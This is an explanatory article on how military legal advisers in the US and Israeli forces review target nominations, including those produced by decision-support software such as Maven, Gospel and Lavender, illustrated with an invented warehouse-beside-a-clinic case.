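# Military legal advisers' review of machine-generated target lists

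## What a military legal adviser does, and the law the adviser applies

A military legal adviser is a lawyer, usually in uniform, who advises a commander on the law of armed conflict, the rules on whom and what a force may attack and by what means. The Red Cross and many civilian lawyers prefer to call these rules international humanitarian law. Americans call the adviser a judge advocate, or JAG. Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, count about 5,000 military attorneys on active duty in the United States, roughly 0.4 per cent of the force. Much of their work is ordinary legal work such as courts-martial, wills, tenancy disputes and contracts. Advising on military operations is one part of the job.

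An adviser who works on strikes reviews target nominations, which are unapproved proposals to attack a person or object. Each nomination comes with a target package, a file covering the target's identity and location, the intelligence, the expected civilian harm, the weapon and the purpose of the strike. A nomination has legal approval once the adviser records an opinion that the strike would be lawful. Analysts have long built nominations from photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Armed forces now also use decision-support systems, software that sorts data and recommends targets or actions while formally leaving the decision to people. The law of armed conflict has no separate rules for nominations that began in software, so the adviser has to ask the same legal questions about them as about any others.

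### Article 82

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to ensure that legal advisers are available to commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level". The Protocol, a 1977 treaty, supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. The Conventions had no such rule. According to *Role of legal advisers in armed forces* (1978), Canadian experts introduced it during preparatory work between 1971 and 1973.

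The drafters defined neither phrase. Under the interpretation in *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a guidance note from the International Committee of the Red Cross, every state must create the post, but one state may put lawyers at nearly every level of command, another only at its higher headquarters, and a third may call on them only in exceptional situations. Dinstein (2021), in *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, describes how advisers have moved down from divisions to brigades, and sometimes to smaller units acting alone, while in air campaigns they usually work at the central command. The wording does not oblige a state to put each strike before a lawyer, so where this happens, it is because a force has ordered it.

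The United States and Israel, the two states with the best-known targeting software, are not parties to the Protocol. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Both still employ legal advisers, and the usual legal basis is custom, meaning a general practice that states accept as binding whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC lists the duty to provide legal advisers as a customary rule for every state, in both civil and international wars. The United States objects to many other parts of the Protocol, but Dinstein notes that it does not dissent from Article 82. Earlier US administrations concluded that many of the Protocol's rules either reflect custom or match what American forces already do. The American Branch of the International Law Association (2020) cited those conclusions when it urged a new review of the treaty.

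American domestic rules add further requirements. An older Department of Defense directive required qualified advisers to be "immediately available at all levels of command" for both planning and execution, a much stricter standard than "when necessary". The directive in the department's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* dates from July 2020. Federal statute also bars anyone in the department from interfering with the independent advice of each service's top lawyer, and Baker and colleagues expect the same independence of judge advocates who serve with commanders.

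Although legal advisers are independent, the commander makes the decision. American forces put this as "JAGs advise; commanders decide", and their doctrine holds the commander responsible for everything the unit does, whatever the lawyer said. The only exception Dinstein knows of is Israel, where military lawyers can in practice veto a commander. The Winograd Commission, which examined Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting and not spend crucial time consulting lawyers. Dinstein replies that the lawyers sit at the headquarters of large formations, where staff discussions go on all day anyway, and that commanders often start the consultation themselves.

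Advisers' influence in practice can differ from their formal powers. Craig Jones, a political geographer, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other personnel for research on the American and Israeli forces, which he summarizes in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare*. Lawyers from both forces told him that commanders ask them "can we go ahead?", as if legal advice were permission. One senior Air Force lawyer felt "more like a chaplain". But Jones also documents a commander in Afghanistan who struck a convoy carrying civilians even though his adviser had made it "crystal clear" that nobody had positively identified the target and that children were present.

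### The questions, in order

Armed forces differ in how they route a target nomination through a headquarters, but the legal questions vary much less, and one invented case can illustrate all of them. In it, analysts nominate a warehouse at the edge of a town. Trucks arrive there after dark, and in an intercepted call a known fighter tells a driver to bring "the long ones" to the building. A clinic stands across an alley from the warehouse.

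The adviser first considers whether the warehouse is a military objective, meaning an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. It must meet both conditions at the time of the strike. A warehouse full of rockets easily does, but one that the fighters emptied last week probably doesn't, unless there is reason to think they mean to refill it. The contribution may come from an object's nature, location, purpose or use, and "purpose" covers intended future use. The Israeli military's public account of its targeting rules (IDF, 2024) gives the same four grounds, though its summary leaves out the requirement of a definite advantage.

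The IDF applies a different test to people, counting as targetable the members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and anyone who directly participates in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about how much of a fighting role someone must have to count as a member. Cooks and paymasters are the standard hard cases, and a database that links people to an organisation does not settle whether they are members in this sense.

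Suppose the intercepted call is ambiguous and "the long ones" might be roof beams. In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume civilian status, both for people (Article 50(1)) and for objects that normally serve civilian purposes (Article 52(3)). For years the Pentagon did not accept that this rule bound the United States. Its authoritative guidance, the 2015 Law of War Manual, quoted both articles but denied that customary law contained such a presumption, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. One argument for the denial was that a presumption could encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military objectives apart from civilians.

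The Pentagon abandoned that position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then its General Counsel, announced the change in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). American personnel now have a legal duty to presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the available information indicates a military objective. She added that the law does not stop commanders from making timely decisions based on a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. Neither the treaty nor her announcement gives a figure for how strong the indication must be. If the adviser's only evidence about the warehouse is night-time truck traffic, the presumption ought to hold, but two competent lawyers could disagree if the evidence also includes the call.

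The next rule is precautions in attack, the duty to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. For the warehouse, verification might mean another day of drone footage, or asking a second analyst to listen to the call without being told what the first one heard. Reducing harm might mean using a smaller bomb, setting the fuse to delay the explosion until the bomb is inside, approaching from an angle that throws debris away from the alley, striking when the clinic is shut, or giving a warning. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, so the law requires more of a force with a drone overhead and a week to spare than of one under fire.

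The adviser can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after considering precautions, because each precaution can change the balance. Staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of civilian deaths and damage from a strike with a given weapon. For example, they might estimate that a large bomb at noon would probably kill fifteen patients and nurses, while a small one at three in the morning would probably kill a night watchman and break the clinic's windows. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If the warehouse holds the rockets for tomorrow's attack, most lawyers would approve the small bomb. The noon strike would be hard to justify however valuable the target, because a feasible alternative would spare fourteen people. The estimate also depends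 on assumptions, including that the clinic has no night ward and that the rockets will not explode and destroy the clinic.

The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian deaths and military gains such as destroyed rockets, so each strike has to be assessed individually. The IDF states that its procedures require this assessment for every strike and do not permit strikes by category.

A strike that passes all of this may still break the force's own rules of engagement. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines these as official directives on when, where, how and against whom troops may use force. They must stay within the law and are often more restrictive. In the American system, according to Just Security, a cell of military lawyers and operations planners, often with weapons experts and civil affairs staff, writes them as a classified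 appendix to the operations order, and the commander approves them. The rules might forbid any strike within 50 metres of a medical building, or set a number of expected civilian deaths above which the decision goes to a higher authority. According to Baker and colleagues, the adviser's job is to tell the commander which limits are law and which are policy or prudence, because a higher headquarters can relax a policy but nobody in the chain of command can waive the law.

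Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a much earlier legal check, the weapons review, which examines a new weapon, means or method of warfare before its use. Military lawyers often take part in this review.

### From the margins to the planning room

Lawyers have served the American army since George Washington appointed its first Judge Advocate in 1775, but for most of that time they had little to do with choosing targets. Howard Brundage, an Army judge advocate in the Second World War, recalled that the Army classed its lawyers with supply: "We were far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger." During the Vietnam War, according to Jones's account for the Lieber Institute, lawyers were locked out of the rooms where the air staff picked targets.

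In 1968, during the Vietnam War, American troops killed over 300 civilians at My Lai, and an Army investigation listed poor training in the laws of war among the causes. The Pentagon responded with a Law of War Program, launched in 1974. The ICRC's *Availability of Legal Advisers* traces the integration of lawyers into American operations to this program. Lawyers began to help draft rules of engagement, and a new discipline, operational law, grew up around the work. Many veterans believed that legal limits had helped to lose the war, so the discipline's founders presented it to commanders as more than a source of restraint. They argued that many of those limits had been political, and that the law gave armies rights as well as duties. From the start, part of the job was telling commanders that something they had assumed to be illegal was allowed.

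Lawyers first advised systematically on air strikes in the Gulf War of 1990–91, when they vetted planned targets in Iraq from headquarters in Tampa and bunkers in Riyadh. Their reception was mixed, and one senior air force planner had a lawyer removed from the targeting cell. Israel adopted the practice later. A former Israeli military lawyer told Jones that in the 1990s it was "unheard of" to have a lawyer in an operational planning meeting, but that the military now "cannot move without them".

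The lawyers joined mostly deliberate targeting, in which staff prepare strikes over weeks or months. Dynamic targeting, against targets that appear during operations, leaves minutes or hours and has become the larger share. According to Jones's Lieber Institute essay, it accounted for about 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against the Islamic State that began in 2014. At one headquarters in Baghdad, the lawyers and the other approving staff each held a table tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other, and the commander authorised the strike when all showed green. This process, including legal approval, sometimes took seconds, and it predates all of the software now in dispute.

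The standing of the American advisers has been a political matter since 2025. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and Human Rights Watch argues that this undermined legal oversight of combat. The link to any given strike is indirect because, as Baker and colleagues point out, those top lawyers give no operational advice to commanders in the field, though they recruit and train the people who do. *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026), from the Pentagon's news service, reports that in March 2026 Hegseth called for a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of legal offices that he described as bloated and duplicative. He complained partly that bureaucracy kept judge advocates from advising. In May he ordered a standing panel, which will report to him, on the whole military legal system. Steven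 Lepper, a retired Air Force general and judge advocate, objected in Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) that Hegseth had offered no evidence that lawyers slow battlefield decisions.

### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

Three decision-support systems dominate the public debate. The American one is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. Maven grew out of a 2017 project that used software to pick out objects in drone video. It puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map, flags possible targets and helps staff pass them on for a decision.

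The Israeli military (IDF) first used Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) in a 2021 operation in Gaza. The IDF describes Gospel as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests to an analyst which buildings or other physical objects are more likely to be linked to an armed group. Press reports citing unnamed sources have described it as a system that selects targets by itself, which the IDF rejects as completely false.

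Some reports have presented Lavender as a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack. The IDF calls it a database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups in Gaza, and denies that inclusion is enough to make anyone a target.

Much of the dispute is about the word "sole". According to Israel, neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target, since an analyst must examine the suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. A suggestion can still carry a great deal of weight under these rules. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that such systems merely assist. Drawing on reports of Israeli use since October 2023, they argue that the software has moved into the identification, selection and nomination of targets, and that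 it could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. Their argument would also apply to Maven.

In the IDF account, an analyst, an intelligence officer and an operational commander come between a machine's suggestion and a strike. The commander weighs legal considerations and the input of officers from "different professions", among other things, but the account does not name a lawyer in this sequence.

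## How a machine-nominated target goes through legal review

American doctrine is more specific about the lawyer's part in targeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the manual for targeting by forces of more than one service. Under it, the senior lawyer on a commander's staff advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement as the staff recommend and choose targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Integration of Legal Support in the Air Operations Center* covers the lawyers' daily work in the headquarters that plans and runs an air campaign.

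Staff used to work through the targeting process in eight or nine separate programs. Maven Smart System now combines many of the steps in one program. Every American regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the workflow at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, a third-party web page, has a transcript of the talk and a description of each screen. The talk was a ten-minute product showcase, so a real headquarters may well include steps that Stanley left out.

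### Detection, nomination and vetting

Suppose software gives the first sign of the warehouse beside the clinic. A computer-vision model, a program trained to identify objects in images, draws boxes around the trucks in night-time drone video. An operator right-clicks on a box and selects "Nominate to board", and the detection becomes a card on a shared display. Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), a repost of a Business Insider report, quotes Stanley's narration as "left click, right click, left click".

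The box only means that part of the image looks like a truck. The intelligence staff have to work out who owns the truck and whether the building contributes anything to the fighting. The joint manual calls this early proposal a "target development nomination", which is in effect a request for that work. Officers nominate the target again much later, when they ask for a strike in a particular period. The columns on Stanley's board ran from "deliberate" and "dynamic", through "pending pairing", where a target waits for a weapon, to "complete". None was labelled for vetting or legal review, though lawyers may do their part in the target's file or at a meeting instead. Still, a card's position on such a board can overstate how far the evidence for the target has been developed.

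Analysts next open an electronic target folder, the digital form of the target package. Its linked web pages hold intelligence, operational, planning and legal information. The warehouse's folder would contain the imagery, the coordinates, the transcript of the intercepted call, an account of what the building does for the armed group and, later, the exact points to hit. Maven can put many of the sources on one map, but an analyst still has to work out whether "the long ones" are rockets. Under the joint manual, a target is fully developed only when the intelligence is enough to meet both the legal and operational requirements for a strike.

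Intelligence agencies may then vet the nomination by checking that the staff have understood what the place is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend this optional step for targets that the commander considers easy to mischaracterize or that may have both military and civilian uses. They advise against vetting everything, because analysts would then have less time for the risky cases. The warehouse is an obvious candidate because there is a clinic opposite and the phone call is ambiguous, but an agency that doubts the target cannot stop the commander from striking it. Nothing looks doubtful about a building that an old database record lists as a barracks, so the staff would have no obvious reason to have it vetted.

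An outdated database record may have led to the American strike of 28 February 2026 that hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites press reports that analysts knew parts of the database relevant to Minab were out of date. It also cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a documentary that records went years without review although internal rules required a check every three to five years. The Pentagon had given no official account when Woodcock and Dorsey wrote in July. In May, Lyngaas reported in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that it was not yet clear whether AI played any role in the error.

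If the analyst is right, a lawyer reviewing such a target would have needed to ask when anyone last looked at the building. The Law of War Manual supports asking this, because its feasible precautions include reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals and checking locations against no-strike lists. Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, explains these precautions in the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026).

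After any vetting, a board or similar group validates the candidate by checking that it complies with the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Air Force judge advocates take part while staff build the target lists, so this may be the lawyer's first real look at the warehouse. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are limits on how the force may attack it. The clinic belongs on a separate no-strike list of protected places. Software can instantly compare coordinates between the target and no-strike lists, but it will find the clinic only if somebody has entered it on the no-strike list.

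### The weapon and the collateral damage estimate

Planners now choose a weapon to use against the warehouse, and specially trained and certified staff produce the collateral damage estimate. The Joint Chiefs warn that a forecast made for one set of circumstances may not apply in others, since even small differences can change the effects.

Maven includes a tool that recommends which unit and weapon to use. In the demonstration, the operator could weight criteria such as time to target, distance, fuel and munitions. The tool recommended an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target. Flecto's list of adjustable criteria does not include expected civilian harm, though a collateral damage estimate may enter the process elsewhere.

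A setting called continuous optimization updates the recommendation as the situation changes. This could cause a legal problem, because an adviser approves a particular strike, such as a small bomb on the warehouse at three in the morning. If the aircraft with the small bomb runs short of fuel and the tool recommends another aircraft with a larger bomb, the approval no longer covers the strike. Somebody has to notice the change and send the package back to the adviser.

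### What the lawyer sees and can answer

A target summary can be very short. A sample target card in training slides from a military-law society, ISMLLW (2018), takes up about ten lines. It identifies the target as an enemy headquarters and lists the weapon (a Mk-82 bomb), the desired effect, the military reason for the strike and the kinds of intelligence behind it (human sources and intercepted signals). The collateral damage line gives 250 for day and 12 for night, apparently expected casualties, and the card ends with the instruction "Night time attack only". The slides are not American, but they illustrate a general problem with summaries, which is that a lawyer can tell from the card alone that human sources and intercepts support the target, but not how reliable they are. An American adviser can look in the target folder for more, if they have access and time.

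The adviser may answer that the strike is lawful, as with the small night-time bomb if the warehouse really does hold rockets. Often the better answer is that the strike is lawful on conditions, for example only at night, with the small bomb, and after a drone confirms shortly beforehand that the alley is empty. In the American system, the folder for a restricted target records such limits, and nobody may exceed them without approval from the headquarters that set them. The adviser therefore has to mark which conditions come from the law, because no headquarters can lift those.

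The adviser may also reply that there is not enough information to give an opinion. For the warehouse, that could mean asking for another night of drone footage or a second translation of the call. Under the Law of War Manual, decision-makers must assess the information available to them in good faith. Ezekannagha points out in a Lieber Institute essay that systems like Maven change what is "available" because they collect and sort more data than people could in the same time. If a commander could easily pull up a week of footage of the warehouse, a decision made without it will be harder to defend, and a lawyer can say so when asking for a delay.

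Finally, the adviser may say that the strike would be unlawful, as the noon strike with the large bomb probably would be. Planners can then change the weapon or the time and resubmit the package. If the commander disagrees with the advice, or the adviser is unsure, either can refer the question to a more senior lawyer at a higher headquarters. The commander may still go ahead, but a recorded objection makes it much harder to claim later that nobody saw the problem.

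The Air Force wants lawyers involved so that orders do not "unnecessarily restrict lawful actions or inadvertently permit unlawful activities". An adviser who rejects the warehouse only because a clinic is nearby has therefore also made a mistake, since the law may allow the strike with a suitable weapon and timing.

### Approval, strike and assessment

The air, land and sea components of the force propose validated targets for a set period, often a single cycle of air operations. Staff combine these into one draft list, ranked by priority. If the commander has set up a joint targeting coordination board, it may include a judge advocate. The commander then approves the list or delegates the approval.

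The draft target list can contain more targets than the force has the means to attack, so staff draw a line at the point where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. The order of the list therefore affects which targets the force hits. The Joint Chiefs also tell commanders to consider the wider effect of removing a target, because removing one that seems isolated can make a whole list ineffective. Other officers may therefore treat an adviser's objection to one target, such as a warehouse, as an objection to the entire plan.

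Planners turn the approved list into an attack plan and a daily order to the flying units, and judge advocates help produce both. The unit then carries out the strike. The Law of War Manual's precautions include confirming during the attack that the object is the intended target. Automation could leave fewer people able to do this. After conversations with Palantir, Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the company's software can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve and pass on targeting information.

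After the strike, staff assess its effects. The last panel in Stanley's demonstration showed more than 95 per cent confidence that the target was destroyed, and the same figure for "no collateral damage". Flecto's description does not explain the basis for the second figure, and overhead video can easily miss people inside a building. American law of war guidance imposes no general duty to assess damage after every attack. But if anyone reports or reasonably suspects a violation, commanders should involve their judge advocates immediately. The lawyers review whether the information is credible and advise on preserving the evidence, which would include the target folder.

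### When there are only minutes

The process described so far is deliberate targeting. Suppose the drone films men loading long crates onto a truck at the warehouse, and the truck drives off. The truck is now a target of opportunity, which staff handle through dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same questions apply, but nobody has prepared a folder on the truck, and the lawyer may give advice in a single spoken sentence on the operations floor.

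Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, judge advocates should give critical advice on such targets immediately. They consider whether the data on the target are sufficient and accurate enough for positive identification, whether the strike complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and whether it could endanger friendly troops. They also make sure that the right person has approved the strike. This matters because, under the Law of War Manual, subordinates may make many of the commander's decisions unless directed otherwise. The lawyers are supposed to anticipate problems, so a good adviser will have considered in advance the possibility of trucks leaving that warehouse.

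Ezekannagha argues that the law allows less checking when a unit has to fire back at artillery on incomplete information, but calls for more when Maven supports a planned strike, or a dynamic one without that immediate pressure. Her distinction is useful beyond artillery. If a truck may disappear into a town within ten minutes, that limits the checking that is feasible. If it is parked for the night, the staff have hours, and the software's speed in finding a weapon for it is not in itself a reason to rush the legal advice.

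### What the lawyer does not see

Stanley described the old process, in which people moved detections by hand between programs, as a waste of time. He said it took hours and that Maven has cut that significantly. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) confirmed as authentic, he credited AI with helping American forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Woodcock and Dorsey object that the slower process also gave people room to verify targets, doubt them and assess their legality. Retyping coordinates is not a legal safeguard and introduces errors of its own, but each transfer also put the target in front of another person, who might have noticed a clinic in the image and questioned the target.

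One shared workflow also changes what the lawyer reviews. By the time the warehouse reaches the adviser, software may already have searched the imagery, picked out the trucks, ranked the candidates and suggested a weapon. The adviser can reject the warehouse or ask for conditions, but cannot see the buildings the software passed over or the footage it did not flag. If unflagged footage shows the same trucks delivering flour three nights a week, it bears on whether the warehouse is a military objective at all. There might also be a second rocket store in the fields that the software ranked too low for anyone to look at. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker with a choice between objectives of similar military advantage to take the one that endangers civilians least. A lawyer who sees only one target card can hardly make that comparison, even in a force that accepts the rule only as good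 practice.

Human staffs have always filtered what lawyers see, and an analyst who is tired or committed to a theory will also leave things out. Machines filter on a larger scale, and their choices are harder to question. An adviser can ask an analyst why they chose the warehouse over the store in the fields, but when a ranking model made the choice, the operator may know only that the warehouse ranked higher. The Army's guide to data literacy calls for only a "cursory understanding" of how systems such as Maven function.

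Dorsey and Bo argue more broadly that lawyers and diplomats have concentrated on autonomous weapons and paid much less attention to decision-support systems. They argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can distort human oversight of these systems, and they want governments to include decision-support systems in the debate. Their case study is Israeli, so it is not direct evidence about Maven. Woodcock and Dorsey apply similar reasoning to the American system and describe a "choice architecture" in which people remain involved but increasingly approve outputs when they should be questioning the intelligence. They give no figures on how often American officers reject or change a machine's nomination, which would be the most direct test of the claim.

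A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon directive, last updated in 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify what levels are appropriate. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it.

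The Pentagon's position is compatible with Dorsey and Bo's. A commander can be fully responsible for striking the warehouse and still have chosen it from a list compiled by software. The disagreement is over whether a formal power to decide is enough. Ezekannagha proposes a practical test for one part of the problem. If operators cannot modify or override the recommended fire command, she argues, the system is effectively making the legal determination, even though a person authorises the strike. The same test could apply to the legal adviser's role. An adviser who can reopen the folder, send back the weapon recommendation and call up the candidates the software ranked lower has a much better chance of changing the outcome than one who can only accept or reject the card on the screen.

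## Target approval by the Israeli military's lawyers

On paper, a legal adviser's finding that a target is unlawful binds an Israeli commander but not an American one. This veto only matters for targets that a lawyer reviews. Under Israeli procedure, a lawyer reviews each planned air strike, but ground forces in battle have ordered many of their strikes without consulting one.

### The corps and its wartime expansion

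The Military Advocate General heads the IDF's legal corps and is responsible for legal advice and military prosecutions. The most detailed outside account of the corps's role in targeting is *The tyranny of context* (2015), by two American military lawyers, Michael Schmitt and John Merriam. They put the corps's size at about 1,000 lawyers, roughly 300 of them on active duty. Only several dozen worked on targeting in wartime.

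The corps's International Law Department advises on the law of armed conflict. According to the IDF's *International Law Division* (2021), the department's officers help plan operations, write orders and approve new weapons, and they advise units during operations. In wartime, reservists and officers from elsewhere in the corps join the department to form a larger body, the Operational Law Apparatus. The IDF set up the apparatus in 2007, after its war with Hezbollah, in which only certain units had legal advisers. By the time of Schmitt and Merriam's research, every division in combat had at least three.

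The Gaza war that began in October 2023 required many more lawyers. The Jerusalem Post reports that as many as three dozen full-time lawyers from the department worked alongside about 100 reservists. Some sat with the high command, others at regional headquarters or at division headquarters near the front. On 7 October, the department's lawyers were essentially in position by 11:30 a.m., before most IDF forces had reached the Gaza border area. The paper relies largely on unnamed sources for this account, and its conclusion that commanders got the legal advice they asked for is close to the military's view.

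The headcount also overstates how many lawyers were free to review targets. While the military fought on seven fronts, the same department had to provide rules of engagement for as many as 50,000 soldiers and advise on mass detention, humanitarian aid and the evacuation of more than a million people.

### How a planned air strike reaches a lawyer

Schmitt and Merriam visited Israel in December 2014 at the IDF's invitation, and one of them returned the following February (Merriam and Schmitt, 2015, *Israeli Targeting*). The IDF let them interview commanders and lawyers, read targeting guidance and inspect an operations centre, but it would not let them identify the officers who approve air strikes. They studied the procedures and did not judge any attack. The visits came years before the IDF first used Gospel. In *Inside IDF Targeting* (*Articles of War*, 2023), Merriam added that he had no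 inside information about how Israel was carrying out its strikes in the new war.

The reported procedure starts with the "target bank", a master list of targets that planners prepare in peacetime and add to quickly once fighting begins. A lawyer from the International Law Department reviews each proposed target against a detailed checklist and rates it "Approved", "Conditional" or "Not Approved".

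If the invented warehouse beside the clinic were in Gaza and the lawyer accepted that it held rockets, the likely rating would be "Conditional", with a requirement to strike at night or to clear the clinic first. If the only evidence were trucks arriving after dark, the rating should be "Not Approved", because nobody would have established that the warehouse was a military objective. "Approved" means that the target is a military objective, but any strike must still comply with the rules on proportionality and precautions in attack.

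A target may stay in the target bank until a commander wants to strike it. Staff then have to confirm its location, check that it is still a military objective and repeat the proportionality assessment. If significant new intelligence appears, everyone involved, including the legal adviser, must reassess the target, but this depends on somebody recognising that the intelligence is significant. If rockets are moved out of a warehouse and no sensor records it, for example, the warehouse keeps its old legal rating. A very senior officer at Air Force headquarters generally makes the final decision, and the pilot may abort on seeing unexpected civilians.

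In a 2015 briefing covered by Ynetnews, the IDF showed reporters a document from this process. The target was the Khan Younis home of Ibrahim al-Shawaf, a senior member of Islamic Jihad's military wing. The document listed the coordinates, the people present (al-Shawaf, his family and other activists) and the weapons, including rifles and rocket-making equipment. It recorded no sensitive sites within 100 metres. The lawyers approved the attack on condition that the force watched the house in real time, struck at night and first used a "knock on the roof", a small or unarmed projectile that warns people to leave.

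The conditions depend on one another because families are usually at home at night. Attacking a house then protects neighbours and passers-by more than the residents, who depend on the warning and on somebody watching them get out. The IDF said that secondary explosions confirmed that weapons were present. But it chose this example from thousands of targets, so the document is better evidence of what a careful review looked like than of how careful the average review was.

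The IDF's 2024 statement on Gospel and Lavender, updated in October 2026, covers a stage before legal review. A standing order binding all intelligence officers requires an analyst's check and an intelligence officer's approval. If the legal review that Schmitt and Merriam describe still follows, the lawyer is at least the third person to consider a building that Gospel suggested. But the lawyer receives the suggestion as an analyst's finding, and by some accounts the file may not show that software was involved.

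### Strikes without individual legal review

In the ground forces, by contrast, an Israeli division runs several "attack cells", small teams that find and strike targets as they appear, such as the rocket launchers in one area. Each has a commander, a targeting officer, intelligence officers and specialists in the available weapons. Schmitt and Merriam write that an American targeting cell always includes a lawyer, but none of the Israeli cells had one when they visited. The lawyers advised the division commander and helped write the rules that the cells followed. The cell commander decided on strikes within those rules and referred others to a higher commander, who had a legal adviser.

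Schmitt and Merriam found it "curious" that newly emerged targets did not get the individual legal review that planned targets did, since commanders are most likely to need legal help when attacks are fast and confusing. Former legal officers told them that in some conflicts the planned targets ran out within days, after which the IDF attacked almost entirely newly emerged ones. Gospel may have increased the share of planned targets by helping analysts refill the target bank. More strikes would then get individual legal review, but the lawyers would have to review them faster.

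The IDF makes a further exception when its forces are under immediate attack. It normally requires several intelligence sources to verify a target, with the number and type set out in classified regulations, but it waives this requirement in such cases. *How Israeli Lawyers Vet Bombing Targets*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a similar exception. It is a foreign lawyer's account of a talk that an Israeli military lawyer gave to a visiting group of foreign lawyers. According to this account, lawyers vet every target unless ground forces under direct attack need immediate air support. Even then, the local commander must get approval from superiors with more training in international law if there is time.

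The visitor, who was otherwise impressed, noticed a weakness in the rule. A commander can avoid the process by falsely claiming an emergency, and is unlikely to be caught unless the false claims are frequent and blatant. Honest error may be the bigger problem, because a commander whose soldiers have just taken casualties will probably see emergencies that a lawyer at headquarters would not.

The IDF may since have moved lawyers closer to these decisions. Itai Ofir, who became Military Advocate General in November 2025, said in a speech covered by Kikar HaShabbat's *הפצ"ר מרגיז את הימין* (2026) that during a recent operation, Roaring Lion, legal advisers sat around the clock in the divisions' combat management centres and joined the chief of staff's shifts in the underground command post. He wants commanders to work with a lawyer from the start and not wait for approval at the end. An attack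 cell can reach a lawyer more easily in a division's command centre, but this arrangement does not put a lawyer in every cell.

### Whether the lawyer's opinion binds the commander

At the 2015 briefing, Eran Shamir-Borer, then a senior officer in the International Law Department, told reporters that if a lawyer finds a target unlawful, the commander cannot attack it or appeal the decision. Schmitt and Merriam, however, write that a commander who disagrees can take the dispute up the chain of command, where the Military Advocate General settles it, subject only to the civilian Attorney General. A lawyer's approval does not oblige anyone to strike, and senior officers told Schmitt and Merriam that they sometimes turned down lawful attacks for reasons of policy or publicity.

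Israeli legal advisers answer to other lawyers and not to the commander they serve, which strengthens their veto because an officer who dislikes the advice cannot punish the adviser with a bad evaluation. American judge advocates usually belong to the commander's own unit. Schmitt and Merriam thought the Israeli arrangement reduced the temptation to tell commanders what they want to hear, but also lost the lawyers some trust, because American officers talk more openly to a lawyer on their own team. They were also surprised by how confident Israeli commanders were in applying the law themselves. Overconfidence is a particular risk in an attack cell, where the commander has to recognise a legal problem before any lawyer hears of it.

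In 2025, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, then Military Advocate General, advised that the planned evacuation of Gaza City could not be considered lawful, because southern Gaza lacked the conditions to take in hundreds of thousands more people. According to Israel National News, citing a report in the newspaper Haaretz, the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, then met two other generals without her, and they decided to order the city's whole population out without telling her. She contacted him again to say that the army was not ready and that the plan violated the laws of war.

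The Advocate General's legal decisions are supposed to bind the IDF on operations generally. If the report is right, Zamir got around that rule by holding the meeting without her. The case involved an evacuation, so it does not show that commanders ignored lawyers on individual strikes.

### Did lawyers vet every target in Gaza?

Oren Solomon, a reserve brigadier general who thinks the military's lawyers had too much power, told Israel National News that every target needed their approval and that this endangered soldiers. His criticism is some of the strongest support for the claim that lawyers vet every target. In his example, the army has intelligence that a militant is in a house, but the lawyer forbids a one-ton bomb because it would damage adjacent homes. The lawyer insists on a half-ton or quarter-ton bomb, or on evacuating the neighbours first. The militant escapes while the army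 gathers more intelligence and telephones the residents. Solomon added that commanders abandoned plans in advance because they expected the lawyers to refuse.

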